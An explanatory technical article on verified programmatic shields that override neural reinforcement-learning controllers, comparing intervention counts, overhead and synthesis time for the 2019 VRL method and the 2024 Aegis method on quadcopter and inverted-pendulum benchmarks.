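# How often verified shield programs override neural controllers on control benchmarks, and what they cost

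## What a programmatic shield does and what the experiments count

A programmatic shield is a short computer program that runs alongside a neural network that controls a machine, such as a drone or a car. The shield checks each command from the network. If the command would take the machine out of a region that the shield's designers have proved safe, the shield replaces it with one that keeps the machine inside. Researchers have tested such shields on simulated control problems that include keeping a quadcopter level, keeping a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a cart, and keeping cars in a lane or at a distance from one another.

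These tests measure how often the shield overrode the network, how much it reduced control quality, and how much computing time it added. The meaning of these figures depends on what the experimenters counted and what they divided by.

### The system, the network and the missing proof

The running example in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) is a rigid pendulum that a motor must hold upright, a simple stand-in for a Segway. The system's state at any instant is two numbers, the angle η by which the pendulum leans from the vertical and the angular velocity ω at which that angle is changing. The controller acts on the pendulum through a third number, the control action *a*, which sets how hard and in which direction the motor pushes.

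A digital controller works in time steps. It reads the state, computes an action, holds that action constant for a short fixed interval Δt, and reads the state again. A simulator follows the same rhythm and gets each new state by adding to the old one its rate of change multiplied by the length of the step:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + f(s_k, a_k)\,\Delta t$$

Here *f* stands for the physics of the system. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a pendulum leaning 10° and tipping at 5° per second leans 10.05° one step later.

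The pendulum begins in a start state, which Zhu and colleagues define as any combination of an angle within 20° of upright and a velocity within 20° per second of zero. It must never enter an unsafe state, which in their example means an angle of 90° or more, or a velocity of 90° per second or more, in either direction. A run is one simulation from one start state over a fixed number of steps. A failing run is one in which the network, without a shield, reaches an unsafe state.

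The network, called the neural policy, takes the state as input and outputs an action. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning. The network repeatedly controls the simulated system, a formula assigns a reward to each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. The formula normally penalizes unsafe states, so a well-trained policy tends to avoid them.

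Training gives the policy only that tendency. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a penalty during learning does not guarantee that the finished policy will never choose an unsafe action. More simulation can't guarantee this either, because the start states form a continuum and any number of runs samples only finitely many of them. If a policy gets through 1,000 random runs without a failure, a true failure rate of 0.3% per run is still just compatible with that record at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. This bound holds only for runs of the same length, with start states drawn in the same way.

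The direct remedy would be to prove mathematically that the network itself is safe. Zhu and colleagues tried the leading verification tools of 2019 and found them ineffective for a neural controller that must stay safe indefinitely in a system with complex dynamics. Work on such proofs has continued since, for instance in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024). A shield instead relies on a proof about a much simpler controller, and uses that proof to limit what the network can do.

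### The invariant and the runtime rule

The simpler controller is the verified program. For the pendulum it is a single line, *a* = −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes against the pendulum's lean and motion. Zhu and colleagues obtain such programs with a random search that adjusts the coefficients until the program's actions resemble the network's in simulated runs. The search heavily penalizes any visit to an unsafe state. If the resulting program fails the safety proof, the search runs again using the counterexample.

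What they prove about the program takes the form of an invariant, a set of states φ that meets three conditions:

1. φ contains no unsafe state.
2. φ contains every start state.
3. Whenever the system is in φ and the verified program chooses the action, the next state is also in φ.

A system that starts in φ and stays under the program's control can therefore never reach an unsafe state. To find φ, Zhu and colleagues look for a polynomial *E* over the state variables and let φ be the states where *E*(*s*) is zero or less. A constraint solver searches for coefficients that make *E* positive at every unsafe state and zero or negative at every start state, and that keep *E* from increasing at any step under the verified program. Such a polynomial is called a barrier certificate.

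The proof covers the program and says nothing about the network. The runtime rule connects the two. At each time step the Zhu et al. shield, which later papers call VRL, goes through the following sequence:

1. Compute the neural policy's action for the current state.
2. Use the model of the system to predict the next state under that action.
3. If the predicted state lies in φ, carry out the neural policy's action.
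4. If it lies outside φ, discard that action and carry out the verified program's action instead.

Each time step that ends in the fourth line counts as one intervention. The system starts in φ. At each step, the shield uses the network's action only if it has checked that the action leads to a state in φ. Otherwise it uses the program's action, which leads to a state in φ by the third condition. By induction, the system never leaves φ, so the shield needs to check only one step ahead.

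The shield's guarantee depends on the model, because both the proof and the prediction use it. If the real pendulum is longer or heavier than the simulated one, the guarantee no longer strictly applies. Zhu and colleagues note that engineers who lack the equations can estimate them from experiments, but the proof then applies to the estimated equations.

The invariant φ is also usually smaller than it could be. It only has to meet the three conditions for one program, and the search is limited to sets that a polynomial of limited degree can describe. The neural policy might have recovered from many states outside φ. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a different construction for systems with finitely many states, in which an algorithm computes every state from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe whatever the environment does. A shield built this way blocks an action only when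 safety could no longer be guaranteed afterwards. The Zhu et al. shield can also block actions after which safety could still be guaranteed, because it blocks any action that breaks the conditions of one proof.

A shield is called permissive if it seldom blocks actions that would have been safe. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents Aegis, a shield meant to be more permissive than the 2019 design. Aegis compares the network's action directly with that of a verified linear controller, without predicting the next state.

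### The 2019 test protocol

Most of the figures in this field go back to one experimental set-up. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* covers fifteen simulated systems, including a quadcopter, a pendulum, a cart-pole, an oscillator, several road-vehicle problems and the cooling of a data centre. For each system, the researchers trained a neural policy by deep policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning suited to continuous actions. They then synthesized a verified program with its invariant and ran simulations.

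Each benchmark consisted of 1,000 runs of 5,000 time steps. A step represented 0.01 seconds, so each run covered 50 seconds of the system's operation. The shield checked all 5,000,000 control actions in each benchmark.

Four columns of the results matter most for judging a shield:

- **Failures** count how often the neural policy, alone, violated the safety property in simulation.
- **Interventions** count how many times the shield replaced the network's action, summed over all the runs.
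- **Overhead** is the extra running time with the shield in place, as a percentage of the running time without it.
- **Steps to steady state** give the average number of time steps that a controller needs to settle the system, so that lower is better.

Shi and colleagues used the same protocol for eight control systems. They again simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps from random start states, trained their networks with a policy-gradient method and the default settings of the 2019 code, and explicitly reported failures as runs out of 1,000. They also repeated every experiment ten times and averaged the results, which helps because a benchmark's total count may be only a few dozen events.

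Because the run length is fixed, interventions can make up a tiny share of all steps even if the shield intervened often during the brief stretch when control was difficult. A controller that works well settles a system quickly. In the tests of Shi and colleagues, the neural policies needed 13.3 steps on average. If a network settles the pendulum within about twenty steps, it spends most of the remaining 4,980 holding it still near the upright position, far from the edge of any invariant. Those steps all count toward the total of 5,000,000.

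### Four ways to express an intervention count

Write *N* for the number of runs (1,000), *T* for the number of steps in each (5,000), *I* for the total number of interventions, *R* for the number of runs with at least one intervention, and *F* for the number of failing runs. Write *I*\* for the number of necessary interventions, those without which a safety violation would have followed. The usual measures are then these:

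| Measure | Formula | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step intervention rate | *I* / (*N* × *T*) | Share of all control actions that the shield replaced |
| Per-run intervention rate | *R* / *N* | Share of runs in which the shield acted at all |
| Interventions per failing run | *I* / *F* | Overrides for each run that the network alone would have lost |
| Share of necessary interventions | *I*\* / *I* | Overrides that averted a violation, out of all overrides |

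The per-step and per-run intervention rates can differ enormously. Suppose a shield intervenes 100 times in a benchmark of 1,000 runs with 5,000 steps each. The per-step rate is 0.002% however the interventions are distributed, but the per-run rate is 10% if they fall in 100 different runs and 0.1% if they all fall in one. The per-run rate is the relevant one for estimating how many flights will involve an override, and the per-step rate is almost no help.

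The 2019 results do not include the share of runs with an intervention. Zhu and colleagues report total interventions for every system. They convert one count into a per-step percentage, 0.00828%, or about eight actions in every 100,000, and elsewhere give a mean number of interventions per run. Shi and colleagues also report totals.

The totals still confine the missing rate to a range. Every run with an intervention contributes at least one to the total, so *R* cannot exceed *I*. There is also a floor. Until the shield first intervenes, a shielded run is identical to an unshielded run from the same start state, provided the simulation has no random disturbances. A run in which the network alone would fail must therefore contain at least one intervention once the shield is on, or it would fail in the same way. Putting the two together:

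$$\frac{F}{N} \;\le\; \frac{R}{N} \;\le\; \frac{I}{N}$$

The lower limit is exact if the experimenters use the same start states with and without the shield. With fresh random starts it holds only approximately, which matters most where failures are few. For systems with few interventions, the range is narrow enough to be nearly as useful as the rate itself. Once the total number of interventions passes 1,000, the upper limit is uninformative.

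Interventions per failing run compares how often the shield intervened with how often the network failed without it. A value near 1 suggests that one correction was typically enough to rescue a run. A value of 20 could mean that the shield intervened many times during each dangerous run, or that it often intervened during runs that were never in danger. The ratio cannot distinguish these cases because its numerator comes from simulations with the shield and its denominator from simulations without it. For a network with no failing runs, the ratio is undefined, however often the shield intervened.

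The notion of a necessary intervention is an attempt to settle the matter one override at a time. Shi and colleagues call an intervention necessary if it prevents a violation of the safety specification, and unnecessary if no violation would have occurred without it. This is a counterfactual, and its answer depends on what one supposes about the rest of the run. The most straightforward reading is to freeze the simulation at the moment of the intervention, switch the shield off, and let the neural policy continue alone. In symbols, if the shield intervenes in state $s_t$, set $\tilde{s}_t = s_t$ and let the network π drive the system from there:

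$$\tilde{s}_{k+1} = \tilde{s}_k + f(\tilde{s}_k, \pi(\tilde{s}_k))\,\Delta t$$

The intervention was necessary if some later $\tilde{s}_k$ is unsafe before the run ends. One could instead withhold only that one override and leave the shield on afterwards. This might give a different count, because the verified program may still bring the system back from just outside the invariant, though this isn't guaranteed. The definition that Shi and colleagues give in words is consistent with both readings.

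Shi and colleagues explain that the number of necessary interventions need not equal the number of failing runs, because an override changes the path of the system, and the new path can lead the network into trouble at a later step that the original path would never have reached. Repeated interventions within one episode can also make the two counts differ. Suppose the network pushes a leaning pendulum the wrong way for 30 steps in a row and the shield corrects it each time. If the network alone would have let the pendulum fall from every one of those 30 states, all 30 interventions were necessary, but they belong to one failing run. A high number of interventions per failing run therefore doesn't prove that the shield was overcautious. Only the share of interventions that were necessary bears directly on permissiveness.

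### Three separate costs

A shield can be expensive in three ways, and a design that does well on one may do badly on another.

**Control performance** is the quality of the control that remains once the shield is active. The verified program is simpler than the network and usually slower to settle the system, so every override may cost something. Experimenters measure this either by reward, the same score that guided the training, or by steps to steady state. If *S* stands for the latter, the cost of the shield is

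$$S_{\text{network with shield}} - S_{\text{network alone}}$$

In their 2019 results, Zhu and colleagues compare the shielded network with the verified program alone. This shows how much performance would be lost by discarding the network and keeping only the program, not how much the shield changes the network's performance. Shi and colleagues measured the network alone, the shield alone and the two together, which makes it possible to calculate the shield's effect.

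**Computing overhead** is the extra running time or memory that the shield adds while the system operates. Rare interventions do little to reduce it, because the Zhu et al. shield must predict the next state and evaluate the polynomial at every step. Even a shield that never intervenes uses processor time on all 5,000,000 actions. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) regard calling the shield at runtime as a significant computational overhead of the approach, while Zhu and colleagues describe their overhead as typically a few percent. The difference is partly one of scope, since Corsi and colleagues are writing about shielding in general and the 2019 shields are small programs for systems with few variables.

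Units need some care as well. Zhu and colleagues state overhead as a percentage of the unshielded running time:

$$\frac{t_{\text{with shield}} - t_{\text{without shield}}}{t_{\text{without shield}}}$$

Shi and colleagues give the additional time in seconds and the additional memory in megabytes. Percentage overhead depends on how long the network takes to compute, so the same shield adds a smaller percentage to the running time of a large network than to that of a small one. Overhead in seconds depends on the processor and the number of steps simulated. Converting between seconds and percentages requires the unshielded running time.

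**Synthesis time** is the time a computer needs to find the verified program and prove its invariant. Synthesis happens once, before deployment, and doesn't affect how fast the controller responds afterwards. It must be repeated if the system changes, because the proof holds for only one model. Shi and colleagues, for example, treat 1.0-metre and 1.5-metre pendulums as separate systems, each with its own shield. A long synthesis inconveniences engineers, but it is less serious than a slow runtime check, which is hazardous because the machine may need its next command within a hundredth of a second.

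## Quadcopter: about one intervention for each run that would have failed

The quadcopter benchmark tests whether a controller can keep a simulated drone in stable flight, but it considers only the drone's tilt. The control loop that Shi and colleagues print for it reads the attitude angle η and angular velocity ω, but not height or position. It passes these two values to the neural policy and sends the resulting command to the motor.

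*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* gives no numerical safety limits for this system. Shi and colleagues, who reuse it, count the drone as safe while its pitch (nose up or down) and its yaw (rotation about the vertical axis) both stay below π/2, or 90°. This limit is generous, since a run fails only when the drone has turned through a quarter circle. The limit also covers two angles, whereas their own control loop has one angle and one velocity.

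### The 2019 result

The 2019 neural policy had two hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons. Without a shield, it reached an unsafe state in 182 of 1,000 runs. With the Zhu et al. shield, no run failed, and the shield intervened 185 times in total.

The verified program behind this shield has two branches, each a linear formula with its own invariant. Zhu and colleagues' synthesis algorithm produces such a program when it can't prove one formula safe for all start states. It repeatedly halves the region around a sampled start state until a proof succeeds. Then it looks for a start state that the resulting invariant doesn't cover and starts again there. For the quadcopter, synthesis took 67 seconds, and the shield added 6.41% to the running time.

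Dividing the interventions by all the steps gives

$$\frac{185}{1000 \times 5000} = 0.000037 = 0.0037\%$$

This is one intervention in about 27,000 steps, or one every four and a half minutes of simulated flight. Zhu and colleagues call the number of interventions "remarkably low" as a share of steps on their three classic control problems, which include this one. Yet without the shield, the same network would have failed on 18.2% of its flights.

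The two figures are compatible because a run contains 5,000 steps and a single bad moment among them can ruin it. At 0.0037% per step, the expected number of interventions in a run is 0.185. If interventions fell independently at that rate, the share of runs with at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.000037)^{5000} \approx 0.169$$

or about 17%. So even interventions scattered blindly over the five million steps would touch roughly as many runs as the network would have lost.

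The real interventions were probably spread a little more evenly than that. If Zhu and colleagues used the same start states with and without the shield, each of the 182 failing runs had at least one intervention, which leaves at most three other interventions. Between 18.2% and 18.5% of runs then had an intervention, and at least 179 of the failing runs had exactly one. If the start states were different, the evidence is weaker, because a count like 182 varies by about 12 in either direction by chance alone and so is not clearly different from 169.

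One replaced command was usually enough, which is surprising because it lasts only a hundredth of a second. A plausible explanation is that the failing runs passed close to the edge of the region the network could handle, and a single push inward let the network complete the run. This is a guess, because Zhu and colleagues don't analyse individual quadcopter runs.

The per-step rate also depends heavily on the length of the simulated runs. The shielded network took 7.2 steps on average to settle the quadcopter. If all 185 interventions fell within the first eight steps of their runs, the rate over those 8,000 steps would be 2.3%, more than 600 times the 0.0037% calculated from the published counts. With the same network and shield, and almost the same number of failing runs, the rate would be 0.037% for runs of 500 steps and 0.00037% for runs of 50,000 steps.

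### How Aegis builds its shield

Shi and colleagues fix the form of the program in advance and leave only its numbers open. For a system with state variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a network command *c*, the Aegis shield computes a linear controller's command κ and compares the two:

$$\kappa = \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_n x_n, \qquad \text{replace } c \text{ by } \kappa \text{ if } |c - \kappa| > \lambda$$

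Aegis must find the coefficients θ and the threshold λ, and it finds them by quite different means.

To find the coefficients, Aegis first needs a model of the system. It moves each state variable and the command slightly up and down around a reference state and records how the system's rate of change responds. This gives two matrices of constants, **A** and **B**, and the approximation $f(s, c) \approx \mathbf{A}s + \mathbf{B}c$. Aegis can do this without the true equations as long as it can query the system, but the linear model is most accurate near the reference state.

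Aegis then computes a starting controller with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory. The method picks the coefficients that minimize a running total of squared deviations from the target state and squared commands. It doesn't account for unsafe states, so the controller it produces can still break a safety limit.

To find out whether it does, Aegis computes the controller's maximal output admissible set. This is the set of all states from which the controller, acting alone and forever, never brings the system to an unsafe state. Under the linear model the controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix **M** at each step, so the definition is

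$$O_\infty = \{\, s_0 : \mathbf{M}^t s_0 \text{ is safe for every } t \ge 0 \,\}$$

The set contains only safe states, and a system that starts in it stays in it under this controller. If the set also contains every start state, it is the controller's largest invariant in the linear model. Aegis computes it by linear programming, which requires the safe states to form a convex region, one without holes or dents. Upper and lower bounds on an angle define such a region.

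If some start state lies outside the set, Aegis treats it as a counterexample, adjusts the coefficients and computes the set again. In Shi and colleagues' pendulum example, the regulator's first controller did not cover the start state with an angle of 20° and a velocity of 20° per second. Changing the two coefficients by about 1% or less brought all the start states inside.

The threshold λ comes from simulation. For each candidate value, Aegis runs the system with the network and the linear controller together and counts the safety violations *V*, all interventions *I* and the necessary interventions *I*\*. It looks for the λ that makes this score smallest:

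$$\log(V + 1) - \frac{I^*}{I + 1}$$

The logarithm penalizes violations, and the fraction rewards a shield whose interventions are mostly necessary. Each evaluation requires a batch of simulations, so Aegis uses Bayesian optimization. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to predict the scores of untried thresholds, and simulates the threshold with the highest expected improvement.

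Shi and colleagues tested the result on eight systems: the quadcopter, two pendulums, two cart-poles, two versions of a car that must stay on the road, and a platoon of four cars. They ran the 2019 method ten times, as they did Aegis, using its original code and polynomials of degree 4. They also tried degree 1, which would have made the 2019 check take as little computation as their own, but the synthesis never found a safe shield. For each system, they compared the two methods' results with a rank test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

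### The two printed shields

Shi and colleagues print one quadcopter shield of each kind. The one from the 2019 method predicts the next state $(\hat\eta, \hat\omega)$ and intervenes if a fourth-degree polynomial of that state, fifteen terms long, is greater than zero. Setting one variable to zero leaves a shorter formula for the other. With no angular velocity the polynomial is

$$8.35\hat\eta^4 + 2.24\hat\eta^3 + 5.05\hat\eta^2 - 1.89\hat\eta - 16.13$$

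and with no tilt it is

$$1.25\hat\omega^4 + 0.22\hat\omega^3 + 4.65\hat\omega^2 + 6.75\hat\omega - 16.13$$

When this shield intervenes, it carries out −0.12η − 0.97ω instead. The Aegis shield fits on one line:

$$\kappa = -0.48\eta - 1.29\omega, \qquad \text{replace } c \text{ by } \kappa \text{ if } |c - \kappa| > 0.59$$

The longer program takes more computation, and the two programs behave differently on some states. The polynomial accepts η = 0, ω = −1.7, which would break a limit of π/2 (about 1.57) if ω were a second angle. The printed program therefore better fits the description with one angle and one velocity.

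When the drone is level and motionless, η and ω are both zero and the polynomial is −16.13, far below zero. The 2019 shield will accept any command that doesn't move the drone most of the way to the edge of the invariant in a single step. Aegis computes κ = 0 and overrides any command with magnitude above 0.59, although the drone is in no danger.

If the angles are in radians, as the limit of π/2 suggests, the polynomial reaches zero at a tilt of about 1.05 (60°) when the drone's velocity is zero. The 2019 shield blocks any command that would take the drone past that point. Aegis compares commands, not states. At zero velocity, a command of zero, which makes no correction, differs from κ by 0.48η, so Aegis lets it through until the tilt exceeds 1.23 (about 70°).

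Shi and colleagues attribute the permissiveness of Aegis to this direct comparison with a safe command. The level drone example shows that the comparison can also make a shield stricter. Whether it does so in practice depends on which commands the network gives, and can be determined only from the simulated counts.

### Three counts for the same 182 failures

| Quadcopter shield | Interventions | Per-step rate | Per failing run | Extra running time |
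|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method, original result | 185 | 0.0037% | 1.02 | 6.41% |
| 2019 method, later re-run | 296 | 0.0059% | 1.63 | 12.1% |
| Aegis | 232 | 0.0046% | 1.27 | 5.3% |

Shi and colleagues found the same number of failing runs without a shield, 182 of 1,000. Two independent batches of runs would match exactly only about once in forty tries, even if the networks were equally good. Both teams therefore probably simulated the same trained network from the same start states, which would make the three counts directly comparable. However, Shi and colleagues put the quadcopter network at 0.4 million neurons, while the 2019 network has 500 in its hidden layers, which is evidence that the networks differ.

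In the Aegis paper's own experiment, Aegis intervened 22% less often than the re-run 2019 method (rank test, p = 0.0083). The effect size is 0.92, meaning a randomly chosen repeat of the 2019 method had more interventions than a randomly chosen repeat of Aegis about 92% of the time.

But the original 2019 shield intervened only 185 times, fewer than either Aegis (232) or the later shield from the 2019 method (296). The two results for the 2019 method differ by more than the later results for the two methods do. A likely reason is that the 2019 synthesis relies on random search, which can produce a different program each time. The original quadcopter program had two branches, while the one that Shi and colleagues print has a single linear formula. The figure of 185 is also a single result, whereas 232 and 296 are averages over ten repeats. The quadcopter results are therefore fair evidence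 that Aegis intervenes less than a typical shield from the 2019 method, but no evidence that it intervenes less than a good one.

Aegis has a clearer advantage in time and memory. The percentages in the last two rows of the table come from the 2024 version of the paper. The 2025 revision gives the same quadcopter comparison in seconds, with 0.60 for Aegis against 1.38. It also reports 0.53 against 1.98 megabytes of extra memory, and 14 against 28 seconds for synthesis. The 6.41% in the first row was measured on a different computer, so it isn't comparable with the other two percentages.

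Aegis averaged 313 interventions across all eight systems, and the 2019 method averaged 473. The text also gives an average of 384 for Aegis, which is the mean of the four systems in the 2024 version.

### What the proof covers

Shi and colleagues prove that the linear controller, acting alone, keeps the linear model safe from every start state. They conclude that Aegis corrects every unsafe command, so the systems never violate their safety properties, but the proof does not cover runs that switch between the network and the controller.

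The Zhu et al. shield checks the predicted next state, but Aegis does not. Aegis computes the admissible set during synthesis and never uses it while the system runs, so the network can take the system out of the set with a series of commands that each differ from κ by less than λ. If the controller then takes over, it starts from a state where it isn't guaranteed to succeed. Shi et al. themselves warn that a badly set threshold may leave the system unsafe.

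Their ablation study, in which they remove one component of Aegis at a time, shows how much depends on the threshold. The figures are averages over the eight systems:

| Version | Violations in 1,000 runs | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Full Aegis | 0 | 313 |
| Without refinement of the controller | 43 | 390 |
| With random thresholds | 117 | 642 |

Without refinement, the shield uses the regulator's first controller with an optimized threshold. It had 43 violations, which shows that tuning the threshold can't make up for an unverified controller. The version with random thresholds keeps the verified controller but had 117 violations, more than the average of 79 for the networks without any shield.

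With a random threshold, the verified controller led to more failures than using no shield. Shi and colleagues explain that such a threshold can be too strict, which wastes time, or too lenient, which lets unsafe commands pass. Leniency alone doesn't account for the extra failures, because even a shield that never intervened would fail only as often as the bare network. Alternating between the network and the controller must have caused failures that neither would have had alone. The controller may have taken over in states outside its admissible set, or the switching itself may have upset systems that each could have kept steady.

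The optimization doesn't require zero violations either. With natural logarithms, one violation adds 0.69 to the score, and the fraction of necessary interventions can subtract almost 1. The algorithm would therefore choose a threshold with one violation and 95% necessary interventions, which scores about −0.26, over one with no violations and 20% necessary interventions, which scores about −0.20, because the lower score wins. This did no visible harm in the reported experiments, since the final shields had no violations on any system.

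Ten repeats of 1,000 runs without a violation are good evidence that the failure rate under the test conditions is at most about 0.03% per run. But each repeat may have produced a new shield, so this limit applies to the average over the shields the method produces. For any one shield, 1,000 runs without a violation only show that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%.

The linear model is a smaller worry. Shi and colleagues simulated each system for 5,000 steps with both the true and the inferred equations. The quadcopter had the largest mean squared error of the eight systems, 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, or a typical error of about 0.0004 in the state (0.02° for an angle in radians). But a single path is weak evidence of accuracy near the safety limits, where a linear model is least accurate and the guarantee matters most.

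A proof for the combined system looks possible. The shield keeps the motor command within λ of κ whatever the network does, so the network acts as a bounded disturbance on the verified controller. It would be enough to accept only thresholds λ for which there is an invariant that the system cannot leave under any disturbance up to λ. The 2019 method can already verify programs under bounded disturbances from the environment. A threshold chosen this way might be smaller than the one from simulation, which would make the shield intervene more often.

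## Inverted pendulum: one benchmark, counts from 45 to 40,542

The highest published count for the inverted pendulum is 900 times the lowest non-zero one, while the three quadcopter counts differ by a factor of 1.6 at most. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* contains seven counts for the pendulum, and Shi and colleagues add four. The number of failing runs varies much less, from 41 to 166 in 1,000 where reported.

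### The pendulum and its safety limits

Zhu and colleagues derive the pendulum's equations of motion from Lagrangian mechanics, which describes motion in terms of energy. The solver that searches for an invariant handles only polynomials, so they replace each non-polynomial term with a Taylor expansion, a polynomial that stays close to the original term near the upright position.

The start states stay the same, up to 20° and 20° per second in either direction, but the safety limits vary:

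- 90° and 90° per second, the original limits, under which a run fails if the pendulum falls over.
- 30° and 30° per second, to represent a Segway that must not swing far or fast.
- 23° for the angle. The description of this case doesn't mention the velocity.

In one difficult start, a pendulum 1 metre long with all its mass at the tip leans 20° and is falling outward at 20° per second with the motor off. Gravity adds about 190° per second to its velocity every second. The pendulum exceeds 30° per second after about five time steps, leans more than 23° after about ten, and exceeds 90° per second after nearly thirty. From this start, the 30° limits are therefore stricter than a 23° limit with no limit on velocity.

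With the 90° limits, the verified program needed only one linear formula. The shield never intervened because the network's actions never led out of the invariant, even though the invariant was much smaller than the set of safe states.

For the 30° limits, Zhu and colleagues kept the network trained for the 90° limits and synthesized a new program and invariant, to show that a new shield can adapt an old network to stricter rules without retraining. The network alone failed in 41 of 1,000 runs, which is unsurprising because its training limits allowed swings of up to 90°. The new shield prevented all 41 failures with 414 interventions, about ten per failure prevented.

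The 23° case uses a network with hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons. The network failed in 60 runs, and the shield intervened 65 times. This case had 50% more failing runs than the 30° case but less than a sixth as many interventions.

### Three formulas for the 23° limit

The verified program for the 23° limit has three branches. As in the original two-branch quadcopter program, each branch pairs a linear formula with its own invariant region, here bounded by a polynomial of degree four. When the shield intervenes, the program checks the branches in order and uses the formula of the first region that contains the current state. If no region contained the state, the last line would abort the program, but this can't happen as long as the proof applies.

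For a pendulum at rest, the printed coefficients (with angles in radians) give the three branches regions of −22.7° to 14.6°, −21.1° to 17.4°, and −8.6° to 22.1°. The pendulum can start at −20° or 20°, but no single region contains both angles. Together the regions cover every start state, and at rest they reach to within a degree of the limit on both sides. The formula for the third region, which extends furthest to the right, responds to a lean about one and a half times as strongly as the other two.

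The shield blocks an action only if the predicted next state lies outside all three regions, so a slow-moving pendulum must come very close to the limit before the shield intervenes. This may explain why 65 interventions were enough for 60 failing runs. But synthesis took 1,107 seconds, compared with 67 seconds for the quadcopter.

Zhu and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to find a single linear formula that is safe for this case. In a related test with a low-power motor, limited to actions between −1 and 1, they also tried to train a linear program directly, without the network. Both reinforcement learning and random search failed, despite many adjustments to the learning rates and rewards. When they used a neural policy to guide the search, they quickly found a linear program that stayed within the limit.

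### The eleven counts

The per-step rates below assume that the usual 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps applied throughout.

| Pendulum test | Shield | Failing runs | Interventions | Per-step rate | Per failing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° limits | Zhu et al., 2019 | not given | 0 | 0% | – |
| 30° limits | Zhu et al., 2019 | 41 | 414 | 0.0083% | 10.1 |
| 23° limit | Zhu et al., 2019 | 60 | 65 | 0.0013% | 1.1 |
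| 0.3 kg heavier | Zhu et al., 2019 | 77 | 8,748 | 0.175% | 114 |
| 0.15 m longer | Zhu et al., 2019 | 76 | 7,060 | 0.141% | 93 |
| Degree test, degree 4 | Zhu et al., 2019 | not given | 40,542 | 0.811% | – |
| Degree test, degree 8 | Zhu et al., 2019 | not given | 30,787 | 0.616% | – |
| 1.0 m, 30° limits | 2019 method, re-run | 41 | 50 | 0.0010% | 1.2 |
| 1.0 m, 30° limits | Aegis | 41 | 45 | 0.0009% | 1.1 |
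| 1.5 m, 30° limits | 2019 method, re-run | 166 | 211 | 0.0042% | 1.3 |
| 1.5 m, 30° limits | Aegis | 166 | 120 | 0.0024% | 0.7 |

The number of failing runs is a poor predictor of the number of interventions. The 23° limit and the heavier pendulum differ by only 17 failing runs, but the shield intervened about 135 times as often on the heavier pendulum.

### Heavier and longer pendulums

Zhu and colleagues changed the pendulum's mass and length to test whether a new shield could protect a network in conditions it had not met in training. They used larger networks, with hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons, so that each policy would be nearly optimal for the original system. Training such a network took at least 1,500 seconds. After each change, they synthesized a shield for the new equations without retraining the network, which took 581 seconds for the heavier pendulum and 483 for the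 longer one.

A heavier or longer pendulum needs more torque to hold it at a given angle, so a network trained on the original pendulum is likely to apply too little. If every intervention on the heavier pendulum happened in the 77 failing runs, the shield would have overridden the network for an average of 114 steps per run, or a little over a second. The totals are also consistent with the shield intervening in many runs that would have stayed safe without it.

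The verified program for each changed pendulum was a single linear formula, although the 23° limit had required three branches on the original pendulum. This test may therefore have used different safety limits, which Zhu et al. don't state. They also don't report how often a shield overrode the large network on the unchanged pendulum, so the test can't separate the effect of the extra mass or length from the effect of the larger network.

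Shi and colleagues also lengthened the pendulum, from 1.0 to 1.5 metres, but they trained networks for their test systems instead of reusing one from a different pendulum. The longer pendulum was harder to control, and failing runs rose from 41 to 166. Interventions by the 2019 method rose almost in proportion, from 50 to 211. That count is far below the 7,060 interventions in the 2019 test, where the pendulum was lengthened by only 0.15 metres and fewer than half as many runs failed. A network trained on one pendulum and used on another may need correcting at many consecutive steps, which would explain part of the difference.

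Aegis intervened 43% less often than the re-run 2019 method on the 1.5-metre pendulum and 10% less often on the 1.0-metre pendulum. Both differences are statistically clear, and on each pendulum every repeat of the 2019 method had more interventions than every repeat of Aegis. However, Aegis's 120 interventions on the 1.5-metre pendulum are too few if each of the 166 failing runs needed at least one.

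### The invariant-degree test

The degree of a polynomial is the highest total power in any of its terms. In the 2019 method the user chooses an upper limit for the degree, and the search then includes all possible terms up to that limit. For *n* state variables and degree *d*, the number of terms, including the constant, is

$$\binom{n+d}{d}$$

A polynomial in the pendulum's two variables has 6 terms at degree 2, 15 at degree 4 and 45 at degree 8.

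Zhu and colleagues varied the degree on three of their benchmarks: the pendulum, a car that must avoid the canals on either side of a road, and a platoon of eight cars that must keep safe distances from one another. The car has 4 state variables and the platoon has 16. The researchers recorded a time-out if the method found no adequate invariant within two hours.

| System | Degree | Possible terms | Verification time | Interventions | Running-time overhead |
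|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 6 | time-out | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 15 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 45 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 2 | 15 | time-out | – | – |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 70 | 24 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 495 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| Eight-car platoon | 2 | 153 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| Eight-car platoon | 4 | 4,845 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
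| Eight-car platoon | 8 | 735,471 | time-out | – | – |

Wherever two polynomial degrees each produced a shield, the higher-degree shield intervened fewer times, with reductions of 24% for the pendulum, 4% for the car and 14% for the platoon. Zhu et al. explain that high-degree invariants tend to be more permissive. A polynomial with more terms can follow the boundary of a complicated region more closely, so the invariant can include safe states that a simpler shape would leave out.

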